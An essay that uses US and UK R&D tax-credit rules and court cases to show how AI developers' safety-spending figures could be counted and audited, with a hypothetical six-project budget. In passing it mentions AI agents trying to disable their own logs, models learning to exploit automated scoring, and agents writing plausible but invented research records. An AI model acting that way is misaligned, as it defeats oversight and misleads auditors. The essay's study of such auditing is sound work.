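Companies claim the US research credit on Form 6765. Section G, a new part of the form, breaks down a company's research costs by business component, which is the product, process or software that the research was meant to improve. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025), Section G becomes compulsory for tax years beginning after 2025, so most companies will first have to complete it in 2027. Hehle (2026) confirmed on 19 November, in *Section G Retires the Year-End R&D Credit Study*, that the requirement would apply to 2026 returns.

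For each component, the company enters a name or code, which must match the one in its books so that an examiner can trace each figure to the records. It also states whether the component is a product, a process or something else and, if it is software, whether it is for internal use. The company then reports wages separately for the people who did the research, their direct supervisors and their support staff, along with the cost of supplies, rented computers and outside researchers. Start-ups that use the credit against payroll tax are exempt, and so are most companies with qualifying costs of up to $1.5 million and average sales of up to $50 million.

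Companies list their components from the most expensive down, until the list covers 80% of qualifying costs or reaches 50 entries, and report the rest as one combined amount. A developer with 200 equally expensive projects would itemise only a quarter of its spending. It could also split a doubtful project into pieces small enough to be reported only in the combined amount.

Some large companies will itemise even less. A company with at least $10 million in assets, whose audited accounts state its R&D expense separately, may be able to enter a single amount based on those accounts. If that amount covers 80% of its qualifying costs, the company need not name any projects. This is reasonable for tax, because auditors have already checked some of the figures, but it would not work for safety spending, because nobody audits how a company's R&D total divides between safety and capability.

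A refund claim for the research credit must describe the research, but an original return need not. The IRS's *Research credit claims (Section 41) on amended returns frequently asked questions* lists five items: the business components, the research activities for each one, the people who performed them, what each person sought to discover, and the total costs by type. Since June 2024, companies have not had to name the people or say what they sought to discover when they file, but the IRS may ask for both in an examination. Until 10 January 2027, a company has 45 days to supply any other missing item before the IRS rejects the whole claim.

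The IRS does not accept a description that merely repeats the legal definition of research. In its model answer, a fictional company makes parts from several materials, puts them in a chamber that simulates harsh conditions, and breaks them open to see how deep the corrosion went. An examiner could ask for the results of those tests, but could do little with a statement that the company "experimented to eliminate uncertainty".

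### The UK definition and form

For UK tax purposes, a project is R&D if it seeks an advance in science or technology by resolving an uncertainty that a competent professional could not readily resolve. The advance must be in the field as a whole. The US test depends on the information available to the company, so an AI developer struggling with a problem that its competitors have openly solved might still qualify there. Its claim would be much weaker in the UK, where a problem does not count if a discussion with peers would settle it.

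A UK company claiming R&D tax relief must submit an additional information form before its tax return, or HMRC will remove the claim. The form lists the company's tax references and accounting dates, the senior person responsible for the claim, every agent who helped, and the qualifying costs. It then describes individual projects under the headings in HMRC's *Additional information you must submit before you claim*. The right-hand column shows how an AI developer might complete those headings for a hypothetical project.

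| Item on the form | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Field of science or technology | Machine learning |
| Baseline at the start | The best known monitor catches 60% of an AI agent's attempts to disable its own logs |
| Advance sought | A monitor that catches 90%, with no more false alarms |
| Uncertainty, and why a competent professional could not readily resolve it | Nobody in the field knows whether signals inside the model reveal an attempt before it happens |
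| How the project tried to resolve it | The team built three monitors and compared them on attempts it had kept out of training |
| Relief claimed and qualifying cost | Expenditure credit on £2 million |

The baseline is the most useful item to borrow because it commits the company to a statement of what was already possible, which an expert can compare with published work. A safety version would need a seventh item naming the harm the project was supposed to prevent, because a capability team could complete these six as easily as a safety team could.

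The UK form covers less of a large company's work than Section G does. A company with up to three projects describes them all. A company with more describes at least three and enough to cover half its qualifying costs, but it doesn't have to describe more than ten. For the developer with 200 equal projects, ten projects account for 5% of its spending. According to ICAEW, HMRC has no fixed expectation for the length of each description, as long as it explains why the project qualifies. The company can give details of its competent professional in a separate report, but it doesn't have to.

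### Suder's telephone systems

The U.S. Tax Court's *Eric G. Suder, et al. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2014) describes unusually thorough evidence. Suder's company, ESI, designed telephone systems for small and medium-sized businesses and claimed the federal research tax credit for 76 projects from 2004 to 2007. The two sides agreed that twelve of the projects would represent the rest. The trial lasted three weeks and produced more than 3,500 pages of testimony and 170,000 pages of exhibits.

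ESI developed products through a standard process it had created to obtain a quality certificate. Senior managers approved written specifications, engineers built and tested prototypes, and a laboratory recorded every fault in a searchable database. The court concluded from the planning, testing and repair documents that ESI had started each product without knowing the right design. The documents were more persuasive because the staff had needed them to build telephones.

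Eleven of the twelve projects qualified, including two that ESI had abandoned. The exception was a program that let users change the colours, fonts and buttons on their screens, which the court considered cosmetic. The court extended the result to all 76 projects, treating eleven-twelfths of them as research. Twelve is a small sample for that purpose. If the twelve had been chosen at random, the true share could plausibly have been as low as 65%.

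ESI relied on estimates to divide up wages. Harvey Wende, who led product development, decided what percentage of each employee's time had gone to research. He assigned 100% to most engineers, less to those who did regular maintenance, and 5% or 10% to people who occasionally helped with testing. Wende testified for four days to explain the figures, and the court found him highly credible because he knew the business and its employees well. US courts can accept estimates like these if the company has proved that its employees did research and there is a reasonable basis for the numbers.

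The IRS's expert witness was much less persuasive, despite his doctorate in electrical engineering from MIT. He wrote that half of the projects merely matched products other companies already sold, but he had not compared any circuit boards or code. He also testified that he had used his knowledge of English to sort the projects into routine and non-routine. The court gave his report little weight. An outside evaluator's report on AI projects would also deserve little weight if it classified them from their titles and summaries.

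The IRS did win on Suder's pay. He earned between $8.7 million and $11 million a year for about 20 to 30 hours of work a week, and his wages made up roughly two-thirds of the research wages that ESI claimed. The court found his pay unreasonably high and set a lower amount. An AI developer that reports safety spending in dollars could similarly inflate the figure by charging its safety team a high internal price for chips. If the chips cost the company $2 an hour and it charges the team $4, its reported safety spending on computing doubles without any extra research. Reporting chip-hours alongside dollars would expose this.

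### Four US claims that fell short

At Siemer Milling, a flour company in Illinois, the vice president of production also estimated the hours spent on research projects and collected documents from the time. The company's accountants prepared the claims from company documents and interviews with staff, as Tax Notes' *Flour Milling Company Denied Increased Research Activity Credit* describes.

In the U.S. Tax Court's *Siemer Milling Company v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2019), the company lost on every project because it had not proved that it faced real uncertainty or that it had used a process of experimentation to resolve it. RSM's *Tax Court disallows R&D credit for insufficient evidence* (2019) puts the disallowed credits at $122,424 for 2011 and $116,246 for 2012. Wende's estimates were useful to ESI because its other records had already established that it had done research,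 which Siemer failed to establish.

The court nevertheless found that Siemer had acted in good faith by relying on its accountants, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Case* (2019). A company can therefore rely on professional advisers in good faith and still make a claim in which nothing qualifies.

In 2023 the Tax Court refused to count any of an executive's time at Nevco, a scoreboard maker, as a research cost, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2024 in *Scott Moore v. CIR*. Nevco's payroll records logged how long people worked but not what they did, and the executive could not estimate even roughly how much of his time went to qualifying research. He also had not directly supervised or supported the director of engineering, whose own salary the IRS was willing to accept as a research cost.

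Testimony about executives had failed in an earlier dispute over the wages of two people at Farouk Systems. The Tax Court did not believe the witnesses and found no proof of how much of the wages, if any, paid for research, according to Tax Notes' *Fifth Circuit Partially Affirms Tax Court Decision in Research Credits Case*. AI developers could easily exaggerate their executives' time too, since a chief executive who discusses safety every week is not necessarily doing or supervising safety research.

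Phoenix Design Group had a stronger technical reputation than most claimants. It designed heating, electrical, plumbing and fire protection systems for hospitals and laboratories, and its engineers often spoke at industry conferences. It claimed research tax credits for more than 200 projects, three of which the two sides tried. In *Phoenix Design Group, Inc. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2024), the U.S. Tax Court ruled that none of the three qualified and that the company had to pay penalties.

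Phoenix described a six-stage design process, but at trial it did not clearly distinguish the work of its different kinds of engineers or explain what its drafting staff did. The judge plainly admired the engineers, but difficult and valuable work is not research if people can do it by applying what they already know. For the same reason, an impressive safety team probably would not prove an AI developer's research claim.

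These disputes can also take a long time. In February 2026 the U.S. Tax Court decided *Gary C. George and Robin A. George v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2026), which concerned a company's research on broiler chickens between 2012 and 2014. The law firm Taft's *R&D Tax Credits* describes the decision as a reminder that courts will accept estimates only within limits. Few people can remember their working hours from twelve years earlier. AI developers would need to decide which logs to keep before anyone disputed a figure, since they may otherwise delete most of them to save space.

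### The competent professional in UK tribunals

UK tribunals have put more weight on expert evidence, because the UK definition of R&D refers to a competent professional. In *Get Onbord Ltd v HMRC* (2024), a start-up had used AI to automate identity checks and risk assessments for new customers. HMRC thought the company had only combined existing tools. The tribunal ruled for the company, accepting its technical witness's evidence that it had sought a real advance. HMRC had no expert to contradict that evidence.

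Flame Tree Publishing, which publishes books and calendars, lost a claim in the same year. It had no evidence from a competent professional in the technology it said it had advanced. A director may know what a new system does for the business without knowing whether the problems in building it were hard for specialists.

The competent professional can be an employee of the company. This is convenient for AI developers because few outsiders know their methods, but it also gives a company's staff considerable influence over the result. If HMRC brings no expert, a tribunal may have little choice but to believe the only specialist who testifies. An auditor of safety spending should therefore have a technical expert whom the developer did not choose and who has time to read the code.

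### Records an AI developer already has

The successful claimants had some combination of a question written down before the work began, tested alternatives, hours recorded by project, and a witness who understood the details. Most AI developers probably keep records that could supply all of these.

| What helped a claim | Record at an AI developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A question or hypothesis stated beforehand | Research proposal or request for computing | Staff may mention safety to get approval |
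| Alternatives tested and compared | Experiment logs, with settings and results | The same tests may serve capability work |
| Time and costs tied to a project | Tags on computing jobs, staff assignments | The developer chooses the tags |
| Evidence of when development ended | Release decisions | The developer chooses what counts as a release |
| A credible expert | The researcher who led the project | An employee has an interest in the result |

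The records are most convincing in combination, because different people make them for different reasons. Suppose researchers request 3,000 chip-hours in a proposal to test whether a new training method reduces deception, but the job logs show 40 runs under that project's tag, using 12,000 chip-hours. An auditor would want to know what the other 9,000 were for. The researchers may have needed more runs than they expected, in which case the experiment logs should contain the results. If the extra runs instead measured how well the model wrote code, somebody was probably using the safety budget for product work.

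Records of release decisions can help show what a test was for. If managers delayed a model because it failed a deception test, and researchers then tried several remedies, the company has good evidence of both a safety purpose and a process of experimentation. The approval date also helps an auditor identify tests run too late to affect development.

Staff time would be harder to check than computing. Most developers probably won't want researchers to fill in timesheets, and *Suder* suggests that timesheets may not be necessary. A research manager who knew a team of 40 people could estimate the share of time each person spent on safety work once a quarter and defend the estimates in an interview. At a company with thousands of researchers, no single person could know enough to do this, so each team's manager would have to make the estimates.

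### Tags chosen by the developer

Companies will choose their own project names and codes for Section G. Requiring them to match the company's books ensures consistency, but the books may also be wrong. A "safety-evaluation" tag doesn't prove that a job evaluated safety, so someone has to check what the job ran. Nevco's payroll records had the same limitation.

An auditor could test the tags by sampling. If the auditor selects safety jobs at random, giving each job a chance in proportion to its chip-hours, and 5% of the hours have the wrong tag, a sample of 20 would miss the problem 36% of the time:

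*Chance of finding no wrong tags = (1 − share wrongly tagged)<sup>sample size</sup> = 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 36%*

With 100 jobs, the chance falls to about 0.6%. Checking that many is manageable, particularly for a category as small as safety research. The calculation assumes that the auditor can recognise a wrong tag on sight, which will be easy for a job that trains a coding product and hard for one that trains a model to follow instructions.

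If developers tag each job when it starts, their systems should keep a record of the original tag when someone changes it. There can be good reasons for a change, such as when a safety experiment turns out to improve the product and the product team takes it over. But an auditor should be suspicious if many tags change in the week before a company publishes its figures.

### Secrecy

Secrecy can help a research claim. ESI's designs were proprietary, and the Tax Court reasoned that ESI's engineers could not have learned how to build them from public information. AI developers could make the same argument about many of their methods.

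The tax system deals with secrecy by letting officials read documents that the public cannot. A safety auditor could work under a similar duty of confidentiality and publish only the result. Some safety projects, such as tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, would be dangerous to describe in full even if they had no commercial value.

The IRS's model answers are a good guide to how much a company can say in public. One describes how a laboratory developed a new anti-corrosion coating by combining additives in different proportions and testing them under extreme temperature and pressure, but it does not give the formula. The IRS also lets companies identify researchers by job title instead of by name. An AI developer could describe most safety projects at this level without helping competitors or attackers. If it refused to give even this much detail, readers would be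 right to put little trust in its figure.

### Logs and narratives written by AI

AI agents now write much of the software at leading developers, and they can also write the records of that work. Bloomberg Government's *AI Reshapes Software R&D Tax Credits, Eligibility Landscape* (2026), by two tax advisers at KPMG, found no official guidance or court decisions on what this means for the US R&D tax credit. The advisers argue that developers who use AI still face uncertainty, but about different questions. A developer may no longer wonder how to write a database query, but still has to find out which of three AI-generated designs will cope with heavy use.

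That seems right, and some of the advisers' suggestions for records are sensible, such as having engineers write down which AI-generated designs they rejected and why. In their example, a team considers three ways of storing frequently used data and drops one because a simulation suggested it would create a bottleneck, and an examiner could ask to see that simulation.

The advice to relabel bugs as failed experiments is less convincing. A team might rename a ticket called "Bug: Page crashes" as "Failed Experiment: AI-generated concurrency model causes deadlock", on the theory that it was testing the hypothesis that the AI's code would work. But every programmer hopes that new code will work, so the same reasoning would turn all debugging into research. In Suder, the Tax Court referred to its earlier holding, in a case about a bank's money transfer software, that a company resolves ordinary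 bugs by "cookbook approaches and skilled practice, not research and experimentation".

ESI's bug reports were good evidence partly because the laboratory wrote them to get telephones repaired. If engineers start writing bug reports with a tax claim in mind, the reports will become less reliable, and probably less useful to the engineers too. The advisers also suggest measuring how much code a developer writes and discards, as a sign of experimentation. An AI agent can write and discard a million lines overnight, so this measure would be easy to inflate.

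CodeROI (2026) already sells software that automates records and, it says, produces evidence for Section G. Alexander Clifford, a UK firm that handles research claims, warns that AI tools can put invented studies and statistics into the additional information form. The firm has a commercial interest in companies using advisers, but the risk is real. An agent asked to document a safety project could produce a plausible hypothesis, three alternatives and a tidy conclusion for routine work.

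An automatic date on an agent's log would prove when the agent wrote it, but not that the log is true. Auditors should give more weight to records that the computing system creates as a by-product of the work, such as the code that ran, the data it used, the chip-hours and the raw test results. They could then use the log as a guide to those records.

A human witness will be harder to find, because a researcher who supervises a thousand agents is likely to know far less about their work than Wende knew about his colleagues' work.

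An auditor can sometimes repeat an AI experiment, which is an advantage AI research has over flour milling and chicken farming. If the developer has kept the code, data and model, the auditor can rerun a small sample of jobs and compare the results with the log. Some results will differ slightly because of randomness in training, and a billion-dollar training run is too expensive to repeat just to check a tag. But many safety experiments are small, and rerunning them would reveal an invented result much more reliably than questioning a witness.

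## One developer's budget counted under each rule

Good records can establish what a research team did, but the share of research spending a company reports as safety work also depends on how it counts that work. This section illustrates the size of the effect with a hypothetical AI developer that spends $1 billion a year on research across six projects.

| Project | Cost ($m) | Share of the activity that is safety work |
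|---|---|---|
| A. Interpretability research with no planned product use | 40 | 100% |
| B. Preference training for both safety and usefulness | 200 | 10% |
| C. Standard hazard tests before a model's release | 30 | 100% |
| D. A misuse-detection system that the developer also sells | 50 | 20% |
| E. Research on supervising models that outperform their human judges, which also improves training | 80 | 75% |
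| F. Capability work | 600 | 0% |

### Real work like projects A to E

The costs and percentages are made up, but projects A to E have rough counterparts in work from 2025 and 2026. One counterpart to A is Activation Oracles, a 2025 project on Anthropic's alignment blog that trained a language model to answer questions about the activity inside a model. The OECD would probably call A "oriented basic research", which has a general direction but no specific use in mind, like some research on saving energy. But A may not be only about safety. Anthropic describes its interpretability team's work as a foundation for "AI safety and positive outcomes", and a better product could be a positive outcome.

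The closest match for B is *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (2025), but the match is loose because the paper is about training models to reason rather than to follow people's preferences. It combines rewards for correct final answers with rewards for good intermediate steps. The paper presents this as a way to align models with less human supervision, but warns that automated rewards can teach models to exploit the scoring.

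C resembles a 2025 pilot in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for bad behaviour, although those models were already public and the pilot was new, so less routine than C. D resembles the safety classifiers Anthropic was running in 2026, except that D is also for sale as a separate product.

E has the best matches. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), AI models argue over a stronger model's answer to help a weaker judge decide whether it is correct. The judge's verdict can then serve as a reward in training. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) covers tasks beyond any single expert. A heart specialist, for instance, may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what is wrong with the patient. The method uses these partial judgements to estimate how well an AI system performs. The paper's stated motive is safety,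 but the researchers also used the judgements as a training signal to design workflows for AI agents automatically.

### Six totals from one budget

The table shows how much of each project counts under six rules, in millions of dollars. F counts for nothing under any of them.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything with a safety label | 40 | 200 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 400 | 40% |
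| Main purpose | 40 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 80 | 150 | 15% |
| Apportionment by activity | 40 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 160 | 16% |
| Additional cost | 40 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 130 | 13% |
| 80% rule | 40 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 7% |
| 25% safe harbour | 40 | 50 | 30 | 12.5 | 20 | 152.5 | 15.25% |

The label rule counts a project in full if its description mentions safety, which all of A to E could truthfully do. The main-purpose test drops B and D, which the developer runs mainly for commercial reasons, and counts all of E. Apportionment multiplies each cost by its safety share:

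*40 × 100% + 200 × 10% + 30 × 100% + 50 × 20% + 80 × 75% = 160*

The additional-cost method depends on what the developer would have spent without any interest in safety. The example assumes that it would have skipped A and C, spent $180 million on B and $40 million on D, and still spent $50 million on E to improve its training:

*(40 − 0) + (200 − 180) + (30 − 0) + (50 − 40) + (80 − 50) = 130*

Under the 80% rule, adapted here from experimentation to safety, A and C pass and E narrowly fails. The developer could raise E's safety share from 75% to 80% by reclassifying $4 million of its work as safety. All $80 million of E would then count, and the total would rise to $150 million, an increase of $20 for each dollar reclassified.

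The safe harbour counts a quarter of each mixed project with a safety share of at least 10%, plus A and C in full:

*40 + 30 + 25% × (200 + 50 + 80) = 152.5*

B is exactly at the 10% minimum. At 9%, none of it would count, and the total would fall by $50 million to $102.5 million. The safe harbour in the Code of Federal Regulations is optional. If the safety version were optional too, a developer with good records for E could count its actual $60 million of safety work there and use the safe harbour for B and D, for a total of $192.5 million.

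A company that could choose the most favourable rule for each project could report a still higher total. Even without the label rule, it could use the safe harbour for B and D and the main-purpose test for E, and report $212.5 million, or 21.25%. Each entry would follow a recognised method, but the total would be higher than any one of those methods would give for the whole budget.

Anthropic's published estimate left out mixed work and safety classifiers. The same exclusions would leave this developer with A and C, or 7%, assuming its computing is split the same way as its dollars. Two companies with identical budgets could therefore report 7% and 40%.

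A cap on capability work would require counting capability spending. Dean and Larsen would classify B and E entirely as capability work, because both make models more capable. If D's $40 million of commercial work counts as neither safety nor capability, capability work would cost $880 million, compared with $800 million under apportionment. Switching from apportionment to Dean and Larsen's definition would raise the capability total by only 10%, but it would halve the safety total, from $160 million to $80 million.

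### Counting publications instead of money

Outsiders rarely see a budget like this one, so some count publications instead. In *how much of ai labs research is safety*, Finke used a language model to estimate, from the titles of 378 publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, how likely each was to be about safety. Finke then rounded each estimate to a yes or no.

If the invented developer published one paper on each of its six projects, and the titles of the papers on A to E mentioned safety, this method would give a safety share of 5/6, or 83%. If it kept its capability work secret, the share would be 100%. The second case is more realistic. One reader told Finke that leading developers rarely publish research that improves their best models, so a meaningful answer would require data that isn't public.

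Finke acknowledged that the method's biggest fault was treating every publication as the same size. Its results also depend on where a company posts its work. A reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appeared only on a separate blog, which Finke had not searched.

### Removing the standard tests

C is the easiest project to describe as safety work but the hardest to describe as research, because the OECD excludes routine tests and the US regulation excludes "routine or ordinary testing or inspections for quality control". In one of the regulation's examples, a manufacturer switches to a new paint and needs a new spray nozzle. The maker of the spraying machine tells it which nozzle to buy, and the manufacturer tests the nozzles to check that they work as specified. Those tests are routine because they don't help the manufacturer choose between designs. Running an established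 hazard test on each new model is much the same, unless the developer uses the results to decide what to change.

If C is not research, its $30 million should come out of both the safety total and the research budget, which falls to $970 million. Companies might subtract it only from the safety total, so the table shows both percentages.

| Rule | Safety total without C ($m) | Share of $1,000m | Share of $970m |
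|---|---|---|---|
| Everything with a safety label | 370 | 37% | 38.1% |
| Main purpose | 120 | 12% | 12.4% |
| Apportionment by activity | 130 | 13% | 13.4% |
| Additional cost | 100 | 10% | 10.3% |
| 80% rule | 40 | 4% | 4.1% |
| 80% rule, if E reaches 80% | 120 | 12% | 12.4% |
| 25% safe harbour | 122.5 | 12.25% | 12.6% |

Every total falls by $30 million, which is a much larger share of the total under the strict rules. The safety total falls by 43% under the 80% rule and by less than 8% under the label rule. The developer's models are no less safe in either case, and a figure for all safety spending, not just safety research, would still include C.

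Part of C might be research after all. If $6 million of it paid for inventing new tests, only $24 million should come out.

### Rescuing part of project E

Under the 80% rule, none of E counts, even though it contains $60 million of safety work, twice the cost of C. Some of that work may still count under the shrink-back rule, which applies the test again to smaller parts of a project that failed it.

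Suppose E has two parts. The team spends $50 million developing and testing a debate system, $48 million of it on safety work. It then spends $30 million on training runs that use the system's verdicts as rewards, and $12 million of that goes to safety work.

| Part of project E | Cost ($m) | Safety work ($m) | Safety share | Counts under the 80% rule ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing the debate system | 50 | 48 | 96% | 50 |
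| Training runs that use it | 30 | 12 | 40% | 0 |
| Whole project | 80 | 60 | 75% | 0 |

The debate system passes by itself, so the developer can count $50 million of E. Its safety total rises from $70 million to $120 million, or 12% of its budget. The training runs still fail, though a smaller part of them might pass.

This works only because E's safety work is concentrated in one part. If both parts were 75% safety work, neither would pass. The developer also needs separate costs for each part, and it should have drawn the boundary before it knew the percentages.

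With very detailed records, the developer might also separate out $20 million of safety examples in B and $10 million of its own monitoring in D. The 80% rule would then give $150 million, close to the $160 million from apportionment. A threshold with an unlimited shrink-back rule therefore requires nearly as much record-keeping as apportionment.

Shrink-back can only help the company, because the regulation doesn't let an examiner use it to exclude work from a project that has already passed. If E reached 80% as a whole, all $80 million would count, including the 20% unrelated to safety.

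### Differences that come from the rule

A and C count in full under all six rules, so the original totals differ only because of B, D and E. B has the largest effect. The amount counted for it ranges from nothing to $200 million, and it makes up half of the total under the label rule. Across the other five rules, E varies most, from nothing to $80 million, while B varies by $50 million and D by $12.5 million.

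Apportionment gives a total $30 million higher than the additional-cost method. The whole difference comes from E, because apportionment includes the half of E's safety work that the developer would have done anyway to improve its training.

The main-purpose test, the safe harbour and apportionment give totals within $10 million of one another, but only by coincidence, so the choice between them can still matter. The main-purpose test leaves out $30 million of safety work in B and D but counts $20 million of other work in E. The safe harbour overstates B by $30 million and D by $2.5 million, and understates E by $40 million.

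Their results would differ under a different budget. If the developer moved $200 million from F to B and kept B's safety share at 10%, the main-purpose test would still give 15%, but apportionment would give 18% and the safe harbour 20.25%.

### Differences that come from the assumptions

The choice of rule matters more because most of the percentages are open to dispute. The following table changes one assumption at a time and lists a record that could help settle each one.

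| Assumption | Plausible alternative | Effect on the safety total | Record that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of A is safety work | A quarter of it serves a product | Apportionment: 160 to 150. 80% rule: 70 to 30 | The date when a product team started a project based on A |
| 10% of B is safety work | 20% is | Apportionment: 160 to 180 | Labels attached to the training examples before the run |
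| All of C counts as research | Only $6m does | Apportionment: 160 to 136 | The date when each test first worked, and any changes the results led to |
| 20% of D is safety work | 45% is | Apportionment: 160 to 172.5 | Usage logs, and the date of the decision to sell |
| 75% of E is safety work | 80% is | Apportionment: 160 to 164. 80% rule: 70 to 150 | Links from E's jobs to the training runs that used its results |
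| E would have cost $50m without its safety aim | It would have cost $20m | Additional cost: 130 to 160 | The budget request, and any cheaper plan that managers considered |

The OECD says that companies often start a new project to explore promising results from basic research. If the invented developer did so, it could leave A at 100% and put the product work under the new project. If the interpretability team instead began helping the product team, A's share would need to fall. Under the 80% rule, a fall to 75% would disqualify all of A unless the remaining work qualified under shrink-back.

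Among projects A to E, an error in the 10% for B would change the apportioned amount most, because each percentage point is worth $2 million. The developer might get 10% by counting examples about dangerous requests, but those examples might be longer than the others and use 15% of the computing. Many of the other examples might also teach the model to be honest. Labels written before the run would show what the developer intended, but not how to divide an example that served both aims.

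For D, the answer depends on what the developer measures. Its own safety monitoring might account for 20% of the conversations the system screens but 45% of the processing time, because it uses a slower, more careful check than its customers do. The 20% also excludes sales to customers, which someone could argue should count as safety work too, because a misuse detector prevents harm wherever it runs.

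How D is counted also depends on its history. When a company builds software for its own administration and later improves it for sale, the US regulation treats the improvements as separate software. Suppose the developer spent $35 million on D to protect its own service, then decided to sell it and spent $15 million on a version for customers. If the two stages were separated in the same way, the main-purpose test would count the first $35 million, raising the safety total under that test from $150 million to $185 million. A dated record of the decision to sell would be good evidence of where to split the project.

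E could pass or fail the 80% rule depending on whether the developer measures the percentage by cost or on another reasonable basis, such as staff hours. If E's staff spent 85% of their hours on safety, the project would pass by hours and fail by cost. A developer that chose the basis after seeing both percentages could add $80 million to its safety total.

The 0% for F is also an assumption. If 2% of F was safety work, the apportioned total would rise by $12 million, which is more than D contributes. An auditor could check this by sampling jobs from F, but the developer has the most reason to ask for the check.

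Together, these doubts could nearly double the total under apportionment. The total is $101 million with $30 million for A, $10 million each for B and D, $6 million for C and $45 million for E. It is $196.5 million with $40 million each for A and B, $30 million for C, $22.5 million for D and $64 million for E. Two honest accountants who had agreed on the rule could therefore report different shares of the budget, one 10% and the other almost 20%.

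### Splitting E's shared costs

The low figure of $45 million for E comes from a problem with the word "share". Suppose the developer would have spent $60 million on E for safety alone, or $50 million for better training alone. Doing both together cost $80 million, so some of the work must have served both aims:

*Shared cost = 60 + 50 − 80 = 30*

The remaining costs were $30 million for safety only and $20 million for training only. The 75% in the example comes from counting the whole $30 million shared cost as safety, which brings safety to $60 million of the $80 million project. Splitting the shared cost equally would give safety $45 million, or 56%. Counting it all as training would leave safety with $30 million, the same as under the additional-cost method.

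Nobody can tell from a log which of these divisions is right, but the developer can avoid the argument by publishing the three amounts separately and letting readers divide the shared cost themselves.

### A model disclosure entry for project E

The entry below does this, on the assumption that the developer uses apportionment for its published total. It also includes the results of other rules so that readers can compare the figure with another company's.

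Several items come from existing standards and proposals. The OECD suggests asking about a project's objectives, novelty, methods and types of staff, and how widely its results apply. Dean and Larsen propose linking each research job to any jobs it starts. They would also have companies publish their error rates, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and the ratios used to convert different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100.

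The statement about commercial use is the most important safeguard because readers would learn from it that E improved a product. A description written only to support a safety claim could easily leave that out. All the details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Project and period | E, supervision of models that outperform their judges, January to December 2026 |
| Danger addressed | A model gives wrong or harmful answers that its human judges cannot recognise |
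| Question at the start | Do judges catch more errors after two models have argued about an answer? |
| Baseline | Judges who saw only the answer caught 55% of planted errors in computer code |
| What was new | A debate format for programs too long for one person to check |
| Method | The team compared debate, advice from one model and the answer alone on 2,000 tasks with known solutions |
| Result | Judges caught 71% of errors with debate, but did no better on the longest programs |
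| Wider use | The format may work for other tasks with checkable answers. The team has tested it only on code |
| Approval | The research committee approved the question, project boundaries and budget on 12 January 2026, before any jobs ran |
| Staff | 40 researchers and engineers, with AI agents running most of the experiments |
| Total cost | $80 million: $20 million for salaries and $60 million for computing |
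| Computing | 30 million H100-equivalent hours at $2 an hour, with conversion ratios attached |
| Division of cost | $30 million for safety only, $30 million for both aims, $20 million for better training only |
| Commercial use | Two training runs for the company's main commercial model used the debate system's verdicts as rewards |
| Amount counted as safety research | $60 million, which includes all of the shared cost |
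| Amount under other rules | Main purpose: $80 million. Additional cost: $30 million. 80% rule: $50 million after shrink-back |
| Routine testing | None included. The company reports its standard hazard tests under project C |
| Changes to job tags | In October, staff moved 400,000 chip-hours from E to F after a product team took over an experiment. The figures above exclude them |
| Outside check | An auditor sampled 100 jobs in proportion to chip-hours and found three with the wrong tag. The purpose of one other job remains unresolved |
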